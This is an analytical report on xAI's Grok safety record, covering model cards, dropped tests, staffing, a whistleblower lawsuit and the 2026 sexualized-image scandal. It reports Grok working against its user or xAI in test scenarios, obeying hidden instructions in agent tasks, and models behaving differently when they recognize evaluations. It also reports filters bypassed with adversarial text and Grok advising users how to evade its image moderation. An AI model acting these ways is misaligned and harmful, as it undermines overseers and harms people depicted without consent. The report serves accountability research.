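xAI has become more punctual since Grok 4. It was late again with Grok 4.5, but only by six days, and it published the next card on the day of release. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* already lists a newer model, Grok 4.7. A card for it is hard to find, if xAI has published one.

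### Whether the tests measure the risks

Grok's dishonesty rate fell from 43% to about 2%, but much of the drop may come from changes to the test. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 explains that the new grading no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is fair, since role-playing isn't lying, and the earlier scores may have been too harsh. But xAI has not regraded the older models, so outsiders can't tell how much more honest Grok has become. The 50% limit also means little under the new grading.

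MASK may also be the wrong test for a policy on losing control of an AI. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the test has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI that pursues its own goals to disastrous effect. That goes a little too far, because a system that escaped control would probably have to deceive people, and a habit of lying would make it harder to catch. But the test doesn't measure whether a model would resist being shut down or sabotage its owners' work. A model might also recognize the test and behave well, and xAI admits in the framework that models may act differently when they recognize an evaluation. The limit of one lie in two would be very lenient even for a better test.

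For Grok 4.20, xAI tested the risk more directly. It used another AI system to build detailed scenarios and checked whether Grok secretly or openly worked against the people in charge. Grok acted against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios and against xAI in 4%, compared with 23% and 12% for Grok 4. These rates need interpretation because the scenarios gave Grok evidence of terrible wrongdoing, such as a plan to flood a village, and many people would want it to intervene. xAI set no limit for this test, and the two later model cards don't include it.

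The weapons tests have a different weakness because, as xAI rightly notes, they measure the model's knowledge rather than the answers a terrorist would get from it. Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions of the virology test, nearly three times the experts' average. The refusals and filters therefore matter more. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives the best figures on the filter, which missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry questions. When the tester added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions.

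Taken alone, the filter would meet the framework's limit of 1 in 20 on plain questions but fail it by a wide margin under attack. This doesn't prove a breach, because the model may refuse some of the questions that the filter misses. xAI also never said whether the limit covers attacks, which a published limit should specify.

The latest cards refer to limits that xAI doesn't seem to have published. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 calls the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry "sub-threshold", and the Grok 4.6 card places that model below the framework's thresholds. But neither the current framework nor the two versions before it give such thresholds, so readers can't tell what "sub-threshold" means. The only published numbers for this kind of knowledge are the example limits in the February 2025 draft, and Grok 4.6 far exceeds them. It scored 67.4% on the virology test,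 where the example limit was 15%, and 90% on a test of hazardous biology, where it was 65%. These scores don't violate the draft's limits, because xAI measured them with safeguards off and the limits were apparently for a model with safeguards on.

### Tests that disappeared

xAI has stopped publishing several tests after poor results. One of them dealt with political bias, the subject of most of Grok's early controversies. xAI asked Grok pairs of opposite questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and had another model judge whether the two answers differed in tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is significant bias, Grok 4 scored 0.36. Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without. The test is missing from the next card.

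The same happened with two tests of Grok as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools. In one, Grok 4 went along with 14% of openly malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, and Grok 4.20 went along with 30%. In the other, attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, and their success rate rose from 2% to 33%. xAI nevertheless judged that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than its predecessors. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards include neither test, although Axios reported that xAI was selling Grok 4.5 mainly as a tool for coding and agent work.

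Developers have good reason to replace tests that have become too easy or turned out to be faulty, and some of the tests in the new cards are demanding, such as attacks that unfold over a long conversation. But when a company drops a test after a bad score and doesn't run the old and new tests side by side, readers can't tell whether it fixed the problem.

To its credit, xAI publishes some unflattering results. It admitted in the Grok 4.1 card that it had reported earlier refusal scores as covering six languages when it had tested only English. It also listed its corrections to the Grok 4.6 card, which shows that one set of attacks succeeded more often against the new model than against Grok 4.5 (3.9% versus 1.5%).

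All of these cards describe models that produce text, and they include no tests of Imagine, xAI's separate image generator. xAI reports that Grok 4.5 and 4.6 complied with 0% of requests for child sexual abuse material, but those tests didn't cover the pictures that users could make with Imagine.

### Comparisons with rivals

METR found that twelve companies, including xAI, had published safety policies of this kind by December 2025. xAI published its policy late, but at least eight of the twenty companies that had promised one had still not published one. xAI was also ahead of OpenAI and Google in publishing its system prompts, though the published text was not always complete. Its record was worse on model cards, which other leading developers normally release with a major model.

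Outside assessments are mostly unfavorable. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok through its cloud service, ran safety tests on Grok 4. In its document *Grok 4*, Microsoft warns customers that the model was "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, posed a higher risk of harmful content, and scored lower on resisting attacks. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, but it also wanted customers for Grok, so its warning is more credible than a competitor's complaint.

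Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades developers on what they disclose, not on how safely their models behave. One criterion is whether a developer names the five largest sources of training data from its own products. CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI zero on this criterion because the privacy-policy language CRFM found didn't provide that information. For Grok, the information would show how much the model learns from X.

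xAI does well in one comparison of its own. On an internal hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or borderline requests, against 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Because xAI wrote the test and hasn't published it, outsiders can't check whether it suits Grok's safeguards better than its rivals'. No company's safeguards are very strong. In November 2026 government investigators got past those of Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude to produce plans for an attack on a power grid, according to Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

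### Legal duties in California and Europe

xAI's later frameworks respond partly to new laws. In the version of 30 December 2025, xAI states that it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and it adopts the law's definition of a catastrophe. This covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The earlier framework had used a hundred deaths. The revision also added periodic audits of whether the company follows the framework. It kept both numerical limits and the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks.

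xAI attached a second disclosure to that document, as another California law, AB 2013, requires of companies that train AI on large datasets. It is brief and very general, listing broad kinds of data without naming a single dataset. In the same week xAI sued California to overturn AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. X had already challenged state disclosure laws on content moderation.

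xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. SpaceXAI does publish a summary of its training data for the EU, and updated it for Grok 4.6.

The June 2026 framework takes its terms from the safety chapter and is, in principle, stricter than its predecessors. xAI now promises a full assessment at least once a year, with further checks after a serious incident, and says it will release a model "only" if the risks are acceptable. It has dropped the old exception for beneficial releases. It also now concedes that AI agents can give attackers meaningful help with hacking, and lists filters and monitoring as safeguards in addition to refusals.

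But the new framework is much harder to check. It names no tests, sets no limits, and refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins without defining them. It still doesn't identify who makes the final decision. Readers could see that a score of 71.9% exceeded the 50% limit in the August 2025 version. If xAI published the same score under the new framework, it could call the risk acceptable, and no reader could show that it had broken its own rule.

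### Grok's absence from X's risk reports

None of the three annual risk reports X has published under the DSA mentions Grok as a possible risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She examined how the two products fit together, legally and technically, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. She argues that X should have included Grok in the reports in either case. She also found that X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

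Grok belonged to a separate company from X until March 2025. That could excuse X's earlier reports, though X was already offering Grok to its subscribers. It doesn't excuse the August 2025 report, which X prepared after the merger and published the month after @grok praised Hitler in public threads.

xAI itself had recognized part of the risk by then. In the Grok 4 card, also from August 2025, it explained that it tested for political bias because Grok runs on X, where any bias might "alter the shape of public discourse". The DSA requires very large platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse. xAI had therefore described, in a document that no European law required, the kind of risk that X was legally obliged to consider and left out.

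## xAI's safety staff, 2025 to 2026

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two unnamed sources cited by Siddiqui and colleagues in The Washington Post in February 2026. The reporters said that similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of members. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment. If the figure is right, xAI had never built a large safety department that Musk could cut. Twitter, by contrast, had about 4,000 trust and safety staff when he bought it, and that number fell by 30% in seven months.

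### How xAI divided the work

The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. xAI's risk management frameworks cover roughly the same dangers. The company published four model cards between 20 August and 17 November 2025. If the safety team ran the tests for these cards, two or three people were assessing a new model about once a month, on top of any work on filters and refusals. That would help explain why the card for Grok 4 came six weeks late.

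Rivals with dozens of safety staff may also have many more engineers than xAI, so comparing headcounts can mislead. But much safety work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, takes about as much effort at a small developer as at a large one.

A few senior leaders were responsible for addressing other widespread harms. They oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior (how a chatbot talks and what it agrees to do). The human data team, which oversees the hundreds of tutors who label Grok's answers, also affected Grok's safety, although nobody called it a safety team. xAI originally told people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. Two of the Post's sources said the company had changed that rule by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator said they were told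 that labeling AI-made nudes was fine. Another said their team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

That spring, xAI had asked the human data team to sign a waiver accepting exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Two former employees confirmed receiving it, and the Post obtained a copy. The waiver alone is weak evidence of a change in policy, since people who teach a chatbot to refuse such material also have to look at it. The new labeling rule is stronger evidence, because it removed a precaution whose purpose was clear.

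Musk was urging staff to make Grok more popular during the same months. According to two people, he repeatedly promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings, which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. The Post describes no comparable target for safety. A safety team of two or three people would have struggled to argue against a measure Musk watched so closely.

### The warnings from X

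Two of the Post's sources said that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in messages, that users could use Grok's image tools to make sexual images of children or celebrities, and that such images might be illegal. The Post says the company ignored internal warnings, but doesn't identify the managers who received them or quote their replies. Managers may have considered the warnings and rejected them, or the warnings may never have reached anyone who could change Grok.

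The second possibility is plausible because X's safety staff found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact. Outside researchers had a similar problem in 2022, when the people they used to alert at Twitter were gone. But X's safety staff worked for the same group of companies as the xAI teams, and after March 2025 for the same merged company. An organization chart or a shared contact list would have solved much of the problem at almost no cost.

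The staff at X also had good technical reasons to worry. The usual method of matching uploads against known illegal images misses a picture that Grok has just edited, because the picture is new. To catch it, X would have needed a detector that recognizes what an image shows, but by May 2023 Twitter had lost most of the engineers who built such tools. X had also long allowed consensual adult material, so a detector that only looked for nudity would have flagged many permitted posts.

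Users also noticed that Grok would edit photos of real women, including to undress them, and a June 2025 post on X about this got more than 27 million views. Whatever happened to the private warnings, management therefore had a public one about six months before the sexualized images became an international scandal.

### The departures

In early December 2025, three of the senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced they were leaving. The Post does not name them or give their reasons. That same month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X and made them available to anyone with an account. The company released one of its riskiest features while losing some of the people best placed to assess it. The timing doesn't show that the leaders left because of the release, or that they would have stopped it if they had stayed.

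The next departures came around the time SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Tony Wu, a co-founder who led the reasoning team, left on 9 February. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder in charge of research and safety, announced the next day that he was leaving too. He thanked Musk and said he would stay close "as a friend of the team". Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks, and that only six of the twelve founders remained. Babuschkin, who had publicly explained the February 2025 prompt edit, had left in August 2025 to start an investment firm. Over the previous year xAI had also lost its general counsel, its finance chief and its head of product engineering.

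Most of these people did not work on safety, so their departures are weak evidence of a dispute over it. Musk said the company was reorganizing to "improve speed of execution" and unfortunately had to part with some people. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* notes that several of those who left were using money from the SpaceX deal to start their own companies. Greg Yang, another co-founder, left in January for health reasons. But for a safety group this small, the departures matter more than the reasons for them. Within about ten weeks, xAI lost three of its senior safety and behavior leaders and the founder to whom Nolan attributes its safety work.

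### "Zero safety"

Two former employees gave The Verge a harsher explanation that week. In *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*, Tangermann quotes one of them calling safety a "dead org at xAI". The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot. This person also said that Musk more or less equated safety with censorship and wanted the model to be "more unhinged".

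"Zero safety" is false if taken literally. xAI had trained Grok to refuse some requests, and it ran a filter for questions about biological and chemical weapons. Even the Post's sources counted two or three safety staff. The remark is easier to defend as an opinion about priorities, especially for images, where the scandal of the preceding weeks and the earlier warnings from X both support it.

The claim about Musk's motives is harder to check because the source was describing what another person thinks. It agrees with what Musk has said in public. He objected to filters on ChatGPT in 2022, and xAI promised in 2023 that Grok would answer questions other systems rejected. But this also makes the claim less informative, because anyone who followed Musk's posts could have made it without working for him.

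Accounts from unnamed former employees deserve some suspicion. People who leave unhappy are more likely to talk to reporters, and readers can't check whether a source worked near the safety team or only heard about it. The same people may also have spoken to several newspapers, which would make one account look like several. But employees who criticize an owner as powerful as Musk have reason to withhold their names. One of The Verge's sources said people survived at xAI by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

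The Post's reporting can carry more weight than The Verge's quotations. The Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and had documents to support part of the story. xAI could also easily correct a wrong figure for the size of a team. X eventually supplied Twitter's staffing figures when Australia's regulator demanded them, but xAI chose not to give the Post a number.

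A company can reasonably have few safety specialists if it makes safety part of every engineer's work, and a separate safety department's advice can be ignored. But shared responsibility works only if someone can settle disagreements and engineers have time for safety while rushing to release a model. X's staff could not find the right team to warn, which suggests that although safety was everyone's job at xAI, no one was clearly in charge of it.

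### Devin Kim's lawsuit

The most detailed account under a real name comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024. He was an early member of the post-training team and later led research tooling, the systems researchers use to develop Grok. Before joining xAI, he led a project at Scale AI that produced data to train systems that detect harmful content. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX shares began trading, he sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County, California, for retaliation and wrongful discharge.

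Kim's complaint alleges that he repeatedly warned xAI it was neglecting safety in Grok's development. He was concerned that Grok would encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) also lists misinformation among his concerns. The complaint says that after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Kim worked on re-evaluating its political bias and discriminatory tendencies.

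Kim planned to present his findings to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. Bellan (2026), who read the complaint, reports in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* that Ba called Kim into a meeting before the presentation and told him they should go their separate ways. Kim says Ba gave him no satisfactory reason.

xAI's published tests add an interesting detail. On 19 September, at the end of the week in which Kim was to speak, xAI released the Grok 4 Fast card with the worst political bias scores it has ever reported. The next card, in November, left the test out. Kim's dismissal may have had nothing to do with that decision. But xAI stopped publishing results on the subject he had been studying soon after he left, and it would be useful to know who took over his work.

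The complaint connects Kim's warnings to specific areas of law, including consumer protection, internet regulation and the control of arms and explosives. American employers can usually dismiss someone for disagreeing with them about how cautious to be, but California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct. To win, Kim therefore has to show that he reported suspected violations and that xAI dismissed him for it. He doesn't have to prove that Grok was dangerous in general.

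Kim says he was dismissed just before the presentation. That timing helps his case but isn't conclusive, because Ba might have had another reason or might already have decided to dismiss him. Kim's farewell post is also milder than the lawsuit. In October 2025 he wrote that September had been his last month and that his team had built "some of the world's best systems" for developing Grok. The opening lines that Bellan reproduces mention neither a dismissal nor safety. Many people avoid attacking a former employer while looking for work, so the post is only slight evidence against him, but xAI's lawyers would probably use it.

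### The complaint blames Ba and credits Musk

Kim's lawsuit against Musk's companies blames Ba rather than Musk. It says Musk directed xAI to obey the law and set up appropriate safety tests, and that Ba ignored him. The complaint describes Ba as fiercely opposed to safety measures and determined that xAI should be the first to build superintelligence. It claims he once told Kim, "AI will kill us all anyway," and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Bellan asked Ba for comment, but her article contains no reply.

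The complaint's most specific allegation is that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a model, which it calls Grok Code 1, to avoid testing that EU law required, until Musk "ultimately had to intervene". This is presumably Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released that month. Bellan's report doesn't explain what Musk did or which tests the law required. Any intervention didn't stop xAI from releasing a model that had exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty.

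If the complaint is accurate, it is strong evidence against attributing every failure at xAI to Musk. He may have given sensible orders that a powerful subordinate disregarded. He may also have meant something narrower by safety than his critics do, as he seemed to in 2024 when he backed California's bill on catastrophic risks. That would reconcile Kim's account with The Verge's, because Musk could have wanted tests for biological weapons but regarded limits on insults and sexual content as censorship.

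Kim may also have had tactical reasons to describe Musk this way. If Musk, as chief executive, had ordered safety testing, Kim was following company policy when he pressed for it, and xAI could hardly call him insubordinate. Blaming a co-founder who has already left might also make a settlement easier. The claim may still be true, but these possible motives are a reason not to treat a legal complaint's praise of Musk as neutral testimony.

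The complaint also doesn't explain xAI's safety staffing. Musk ran the company and could have hired more safety staff at any time, whether or not Ba was enthusiastic. He also intervened in Grok's political answers within hours when they annoyed him. If he learned in August 2025 that Ba was evading safety rules, he still left him in a senior post for about another five months.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Coverage up to October 2026 describes no defense in court and no ruling, so Kim's allegations remain untested. In June he became president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had provided xAI with an adviser in 2023. The job makes him a professional advocate for the cause he says he was fired for, though his work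 at Scale AI shows that his interest in it is older than the dispute.

### The hearing in New York

In September 2026 the New York City Council called the leading AI companies to a hearing on safety. Stan (2026) reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath, while Musk's company received a subpoena. Despite the subpoena, the company missed the hearing on 5 October. The council told the company that it would ask a state court to compel it to attend, and on 16 October a representative testified by video.

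Kim also testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training during his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. That is 1.5%, and it closely matches the Post's figure of two or three people. This may not be independent confirmation, because Kim could have been one of the Post's sources. "Safety training" may also refer to a slightly different group than the AI safety team. But the figure now comes from a named witness who worked in the part of the company that did such training.

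Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, quotes Kim as saying he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. Kim also said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026), a Spanish report from the news agency EFE, also attributes to Kim the claim that xAI considered tasteful nudes acceptable. This would not be scandalous in itself, since Musk has openly said that Grok may show partial nudity of imaginary adults. The danger is that the software may not reliably distinguish an imaginary adult from a real person or a child.

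The company's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of global government affairs, testified under oath that she didn't know about Kim's dismissal or allegations. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters afterward that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying, but offered no proof in the published reports. It is surprising that a government affairs manager had missed Kim's lawsuit, which Reuters, Bloomberg and TechCrunch had all covered four months earlier, particularly before a hearing at which Kim was testifying. But in a company this large, she may have been poorly briefed rather than dishonest.

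The choice of witness limited what the council could learn. When Menin described using Grok to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds, Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). She confirmed that a safety team exists, but a member of that team could have told the council how many people it had and whether they could delay a release. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, concluded that AI companies could not regulate themselves. Menin has also proposed giving whistleblowers a share of any penalties the city recovers from AI companies that break the law. This might encourage people like Kim to report problems while they still have their jobs.

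### Safety staff at the end of 2026

After the image scandal, xAI began recruiting for its AI safety team. The Post found advertisements for new safety roles and for a manager to handle police requests. One advertisement sought an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Trust and safety engineers at Twitter used to do similar work, so xAI was apparently recruiting for skills that Twitter had lost through its cuts. The advertisements show that xAI recognized a gap, but not how many people it hired.

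It is also hard to find out who runs safety now. The company doesn't seem to have announced anyone to take over Ba's safety duties, and its current framework doesn't name the person who decides whether a risk is acceptable. More is known about who manages the tutors. In June 2026 xAI put Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, in charge of the human data team, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Garabedian had been at SpaceX since 2021. Musk had again filled an important post from within his own companies, this time from SpaceX instead of X.

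SpaceX has accepted deadlines for building up its safety staff. On 3 December 2026, it and five other companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met members of President Trump's AI task force. The White House said each company would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to announce by then how they would introduce internal controls, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

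These voluntary commitments implement an accord that the companies signed in September. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The text the White House published also sets no minimum size for the internal team, so the two or three people xAI had in 2025 would apparently be enough. The controls are meant to monitor whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a serious danger but has little to do with the image abuse X's staff warned about.

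An outside auditor with access to xAI's staff and records could still help considerably by counting the safety team and checking whether anyone can delay a release, without relying on leaks or lawsuits. The companies also said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, though at SpaceX Musk has enough votes to choose every board member.

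## December 2025 to December 2026: sexualized images and the legal response

X's safety staff had warned managers that people could use Grok to make sexual images of children and celebrities. Around New Year 2026, users got Grok to publish millions of sexualized images, most of them of women and some apparently of children. The merged company owned the image generator, the account that published the images and the network that spread them, so it had several chances to stop them. It added limits only after Grok had begun publishing them in large numbers. By early December 2026, two American states had sued and regulators in several countries had opened investigations, but none appears to have reached a finding about the images.

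### The sexual-content strategy

Virginia's attorney general alleges that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart from its rivals and make money, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Several known facts fit this allegation. During 2025 Musk pressed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok, and the company dropped its rule against labeling sexual material. It also advertised the "Spicy" mode in Imagine, which could turn still pictures into sexualized video. These facts show that the company was deliberately relaxing its limits, but not that Musk made the particular decision the complaint describes.

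In August 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer-protection group, asked state and federal regulators to investigate the mode. In *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI Tool*, the federation complained that any user could make nude videos from images Grok had generated, including images of celebrities and ordinary citizens.

Many businesses legally sell sexual material to adults, and X had long allowed such material. But software that can generate sexual images of fictional adults can usually also alter photographs of real adults to make them appear undressed, so a company that wants to offer the fictional images needs a reliable way to prevent those alterations. Virginia argues that most major AI developers avoided this problem by designing their products not to make sexualized images at all.

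In December 2025 xAI made image generation and editing available to all Grok users, according to the Virginia complaint, as described by the Associated Press in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Anyone on X could now tag @grok in a reply to someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and the account would post the result publicly. The altered picture could appear directly under a woman's own post, where her followers would see it. On 5 January one woman wrote, "Immediately delete this," and told Grok she had never given permission.

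### Why X's usual detection missed the images

Platforms mostly find child sexual abuse material by hashing. Software reduces each uploaded image to a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of images investigators have already confirmed as illegal. A good system still recognizes a picture after someone crops or compresses it. The method rarely flags innocent images, and it works well because abusers share the same pictures for years.

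Hash matching misses a picture that Grok has just edited, because databases of illegal images contain neither the new version nor the original, which is often an ordinary photograph. Once someone has reported the new picture and a specialist has confirmed that it is illegal, its hash can go into the database and block later copies. By then people have already seen the picture and may have saved it.

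A classifier that analyzes what an image shows can catch new pictures, but it makes mistakes about age, especially with teenagers. Since the company controlled @grok, it could also block @grok from editing photographs of real people into sexual or revealing ones. That rule would protect adults too and wouldn't depend on estimating anyone's age.

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters on requests and pictures, adequate testing before release, and evaluation by independent experts. xAI's model cards covered only text, so its disclosures do little to rebut these claims.

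### Counting the images

In the best-known figures, published on 22 January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026). The New York Times published a separate count the same day (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). The research group AI Forensics had published a third earlier that month (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026).

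| Count | Period | Images examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | 65% sexualized; 101 images sexualized children |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualized women |
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

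The Center used AI to help classify its sample and found 12,995 sexualized images. It applied the sexualized share of the sample to a total of about 4.6 million images and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Because the random sample was so large, chance has little effect on this estimate. The estimate for children is less exact because it is based on only 101 images. With sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes about age.

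The Center's definition of "sexualized" matters more than its sampling. It counted images that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The 3 million images therefore range from bikini jokes to possibly criminal material. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, calls all 3 million "non-consensual", but a sample of images can't show whether the people in them consented. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material. Some may well be, but the Center's category is broader than the legal one.

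Press accounts also differ on the dates. The OECD entry has the period ending on 9 January, and The Record gives its length as eight days. The Center's rate of 190 sexualized images a minute is consistent only with an 11-day period, which matches 29 December to 8 January inclusive.

The Center is not a neutral source, since X's 2023 lawsuit against it was still on appeal when it published the estimate. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called Grok a "Mecha-Epstein", and the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, has imposed sanctions on him over his criticism of Musk, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*. But the other two counts make it hard to dismiss the estimate as exaggerated. The Times deliberately counted conservatively and included only images of women, yet still reached 1.8 million.

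The Times also found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Users had already begun asking Grok to undress people, but the timing suggests that Musk's posts made the trend much larger.

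### Musk's answers and the January limits

Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. He asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). As more reporters pointed out that users were making such pictures of children, he warned that people who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences". His warning put the responsibility on users, although Grok was making the pictures and posting them from the company's account.

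He has also denied knowing that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images" (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). A child in underwear isn't naked, so the statement could be true even if the Center's estimate is right. But it conflicts with a lawsuit by Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who alleges that Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked and in other sexual contexts. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported the suit on 15 January, so Musk has at least had notice of the allegation since then.

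X imposed its first real limit on 8 January, when it restricted Grok's image creation on the network to paying subscribers. The number of images fell significantly. The step had some value, because payment deters casual users and leaves records that police can follow. But people who paid could still make the same pictures, and Virginia's complaint says that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

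On 14 January X went further and said that @grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. xAI also said it had blocked users from generating images of people in such clothing "where it's illegal", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). A block based on the user's location protects people unevenly, because the person in the photograph may live in a country with much stricter laws than the user's.

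Thirty-five state attorneys general also wrote to xAI. According to the law firm Kelley Drye (2026), they demanded that the company remove existing images, suspend the people who had made them and let X's users decide whether Grok could edit their posts. X would have prevented much of the abuse if it had given users that choice before launching the editing feature.

### Whether the limits worked

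The restrictions reduced the number of sexualized images on X, but users had other ways to make them. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January @grok was mostly ignoring requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule didn't cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app was still undressing real people.

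In February, Reuters found that Grok would make sexualized images of people even when the user explicitly said those people had not consented. This is more damaging than the leotard finding, because a filter may misjudge how revealing an outfit is, but here the user had already stated the most important fact.

Later reports are harder to interpret because some mix what Grok makes with what the company hosts. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on Grok's platform, some of which could have dated from before the restrictions. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that fights online child abuse, published an investigation. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, wrote that the investigation had found Grok still generating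 banned content. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian account of the same findings, said X had brought Grok under tighter control and that its main failure was now in dealing with what users posted. Both accounts say X still had child abuse material on it, but they differ on how much Grok was contributing.

Investigators from the Virginia attorney general's office also tested Grok. The state's complaint says they found its image moderation inconsistent, and that Grok's answers included advice to users on how to get around it. If so, the company had failed to train the text model not to help users evade the image filter. In October Julie Menin told the hearing in New York that she had made a sexualized image of herself within seconds.

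These spot checks all show that determined or even fairly casual users could still get such images, but they don't measure how often it happened. Nobody seems to have repeated the January counts with the same method, so outsiders can't say how far the total has fallen.

X was also slow to remove the images. Nearly 30% of the images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible a week or more after the Center identified them (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). That is only about 30 images, but they were among the most serious on the platform, and X had recently promised to prioritize removing such material.

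### The European investigations

On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. It also extended an inquiry, begun in 2023, into how X chooses the posts it shows people (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X wants Grok to help select those posts.

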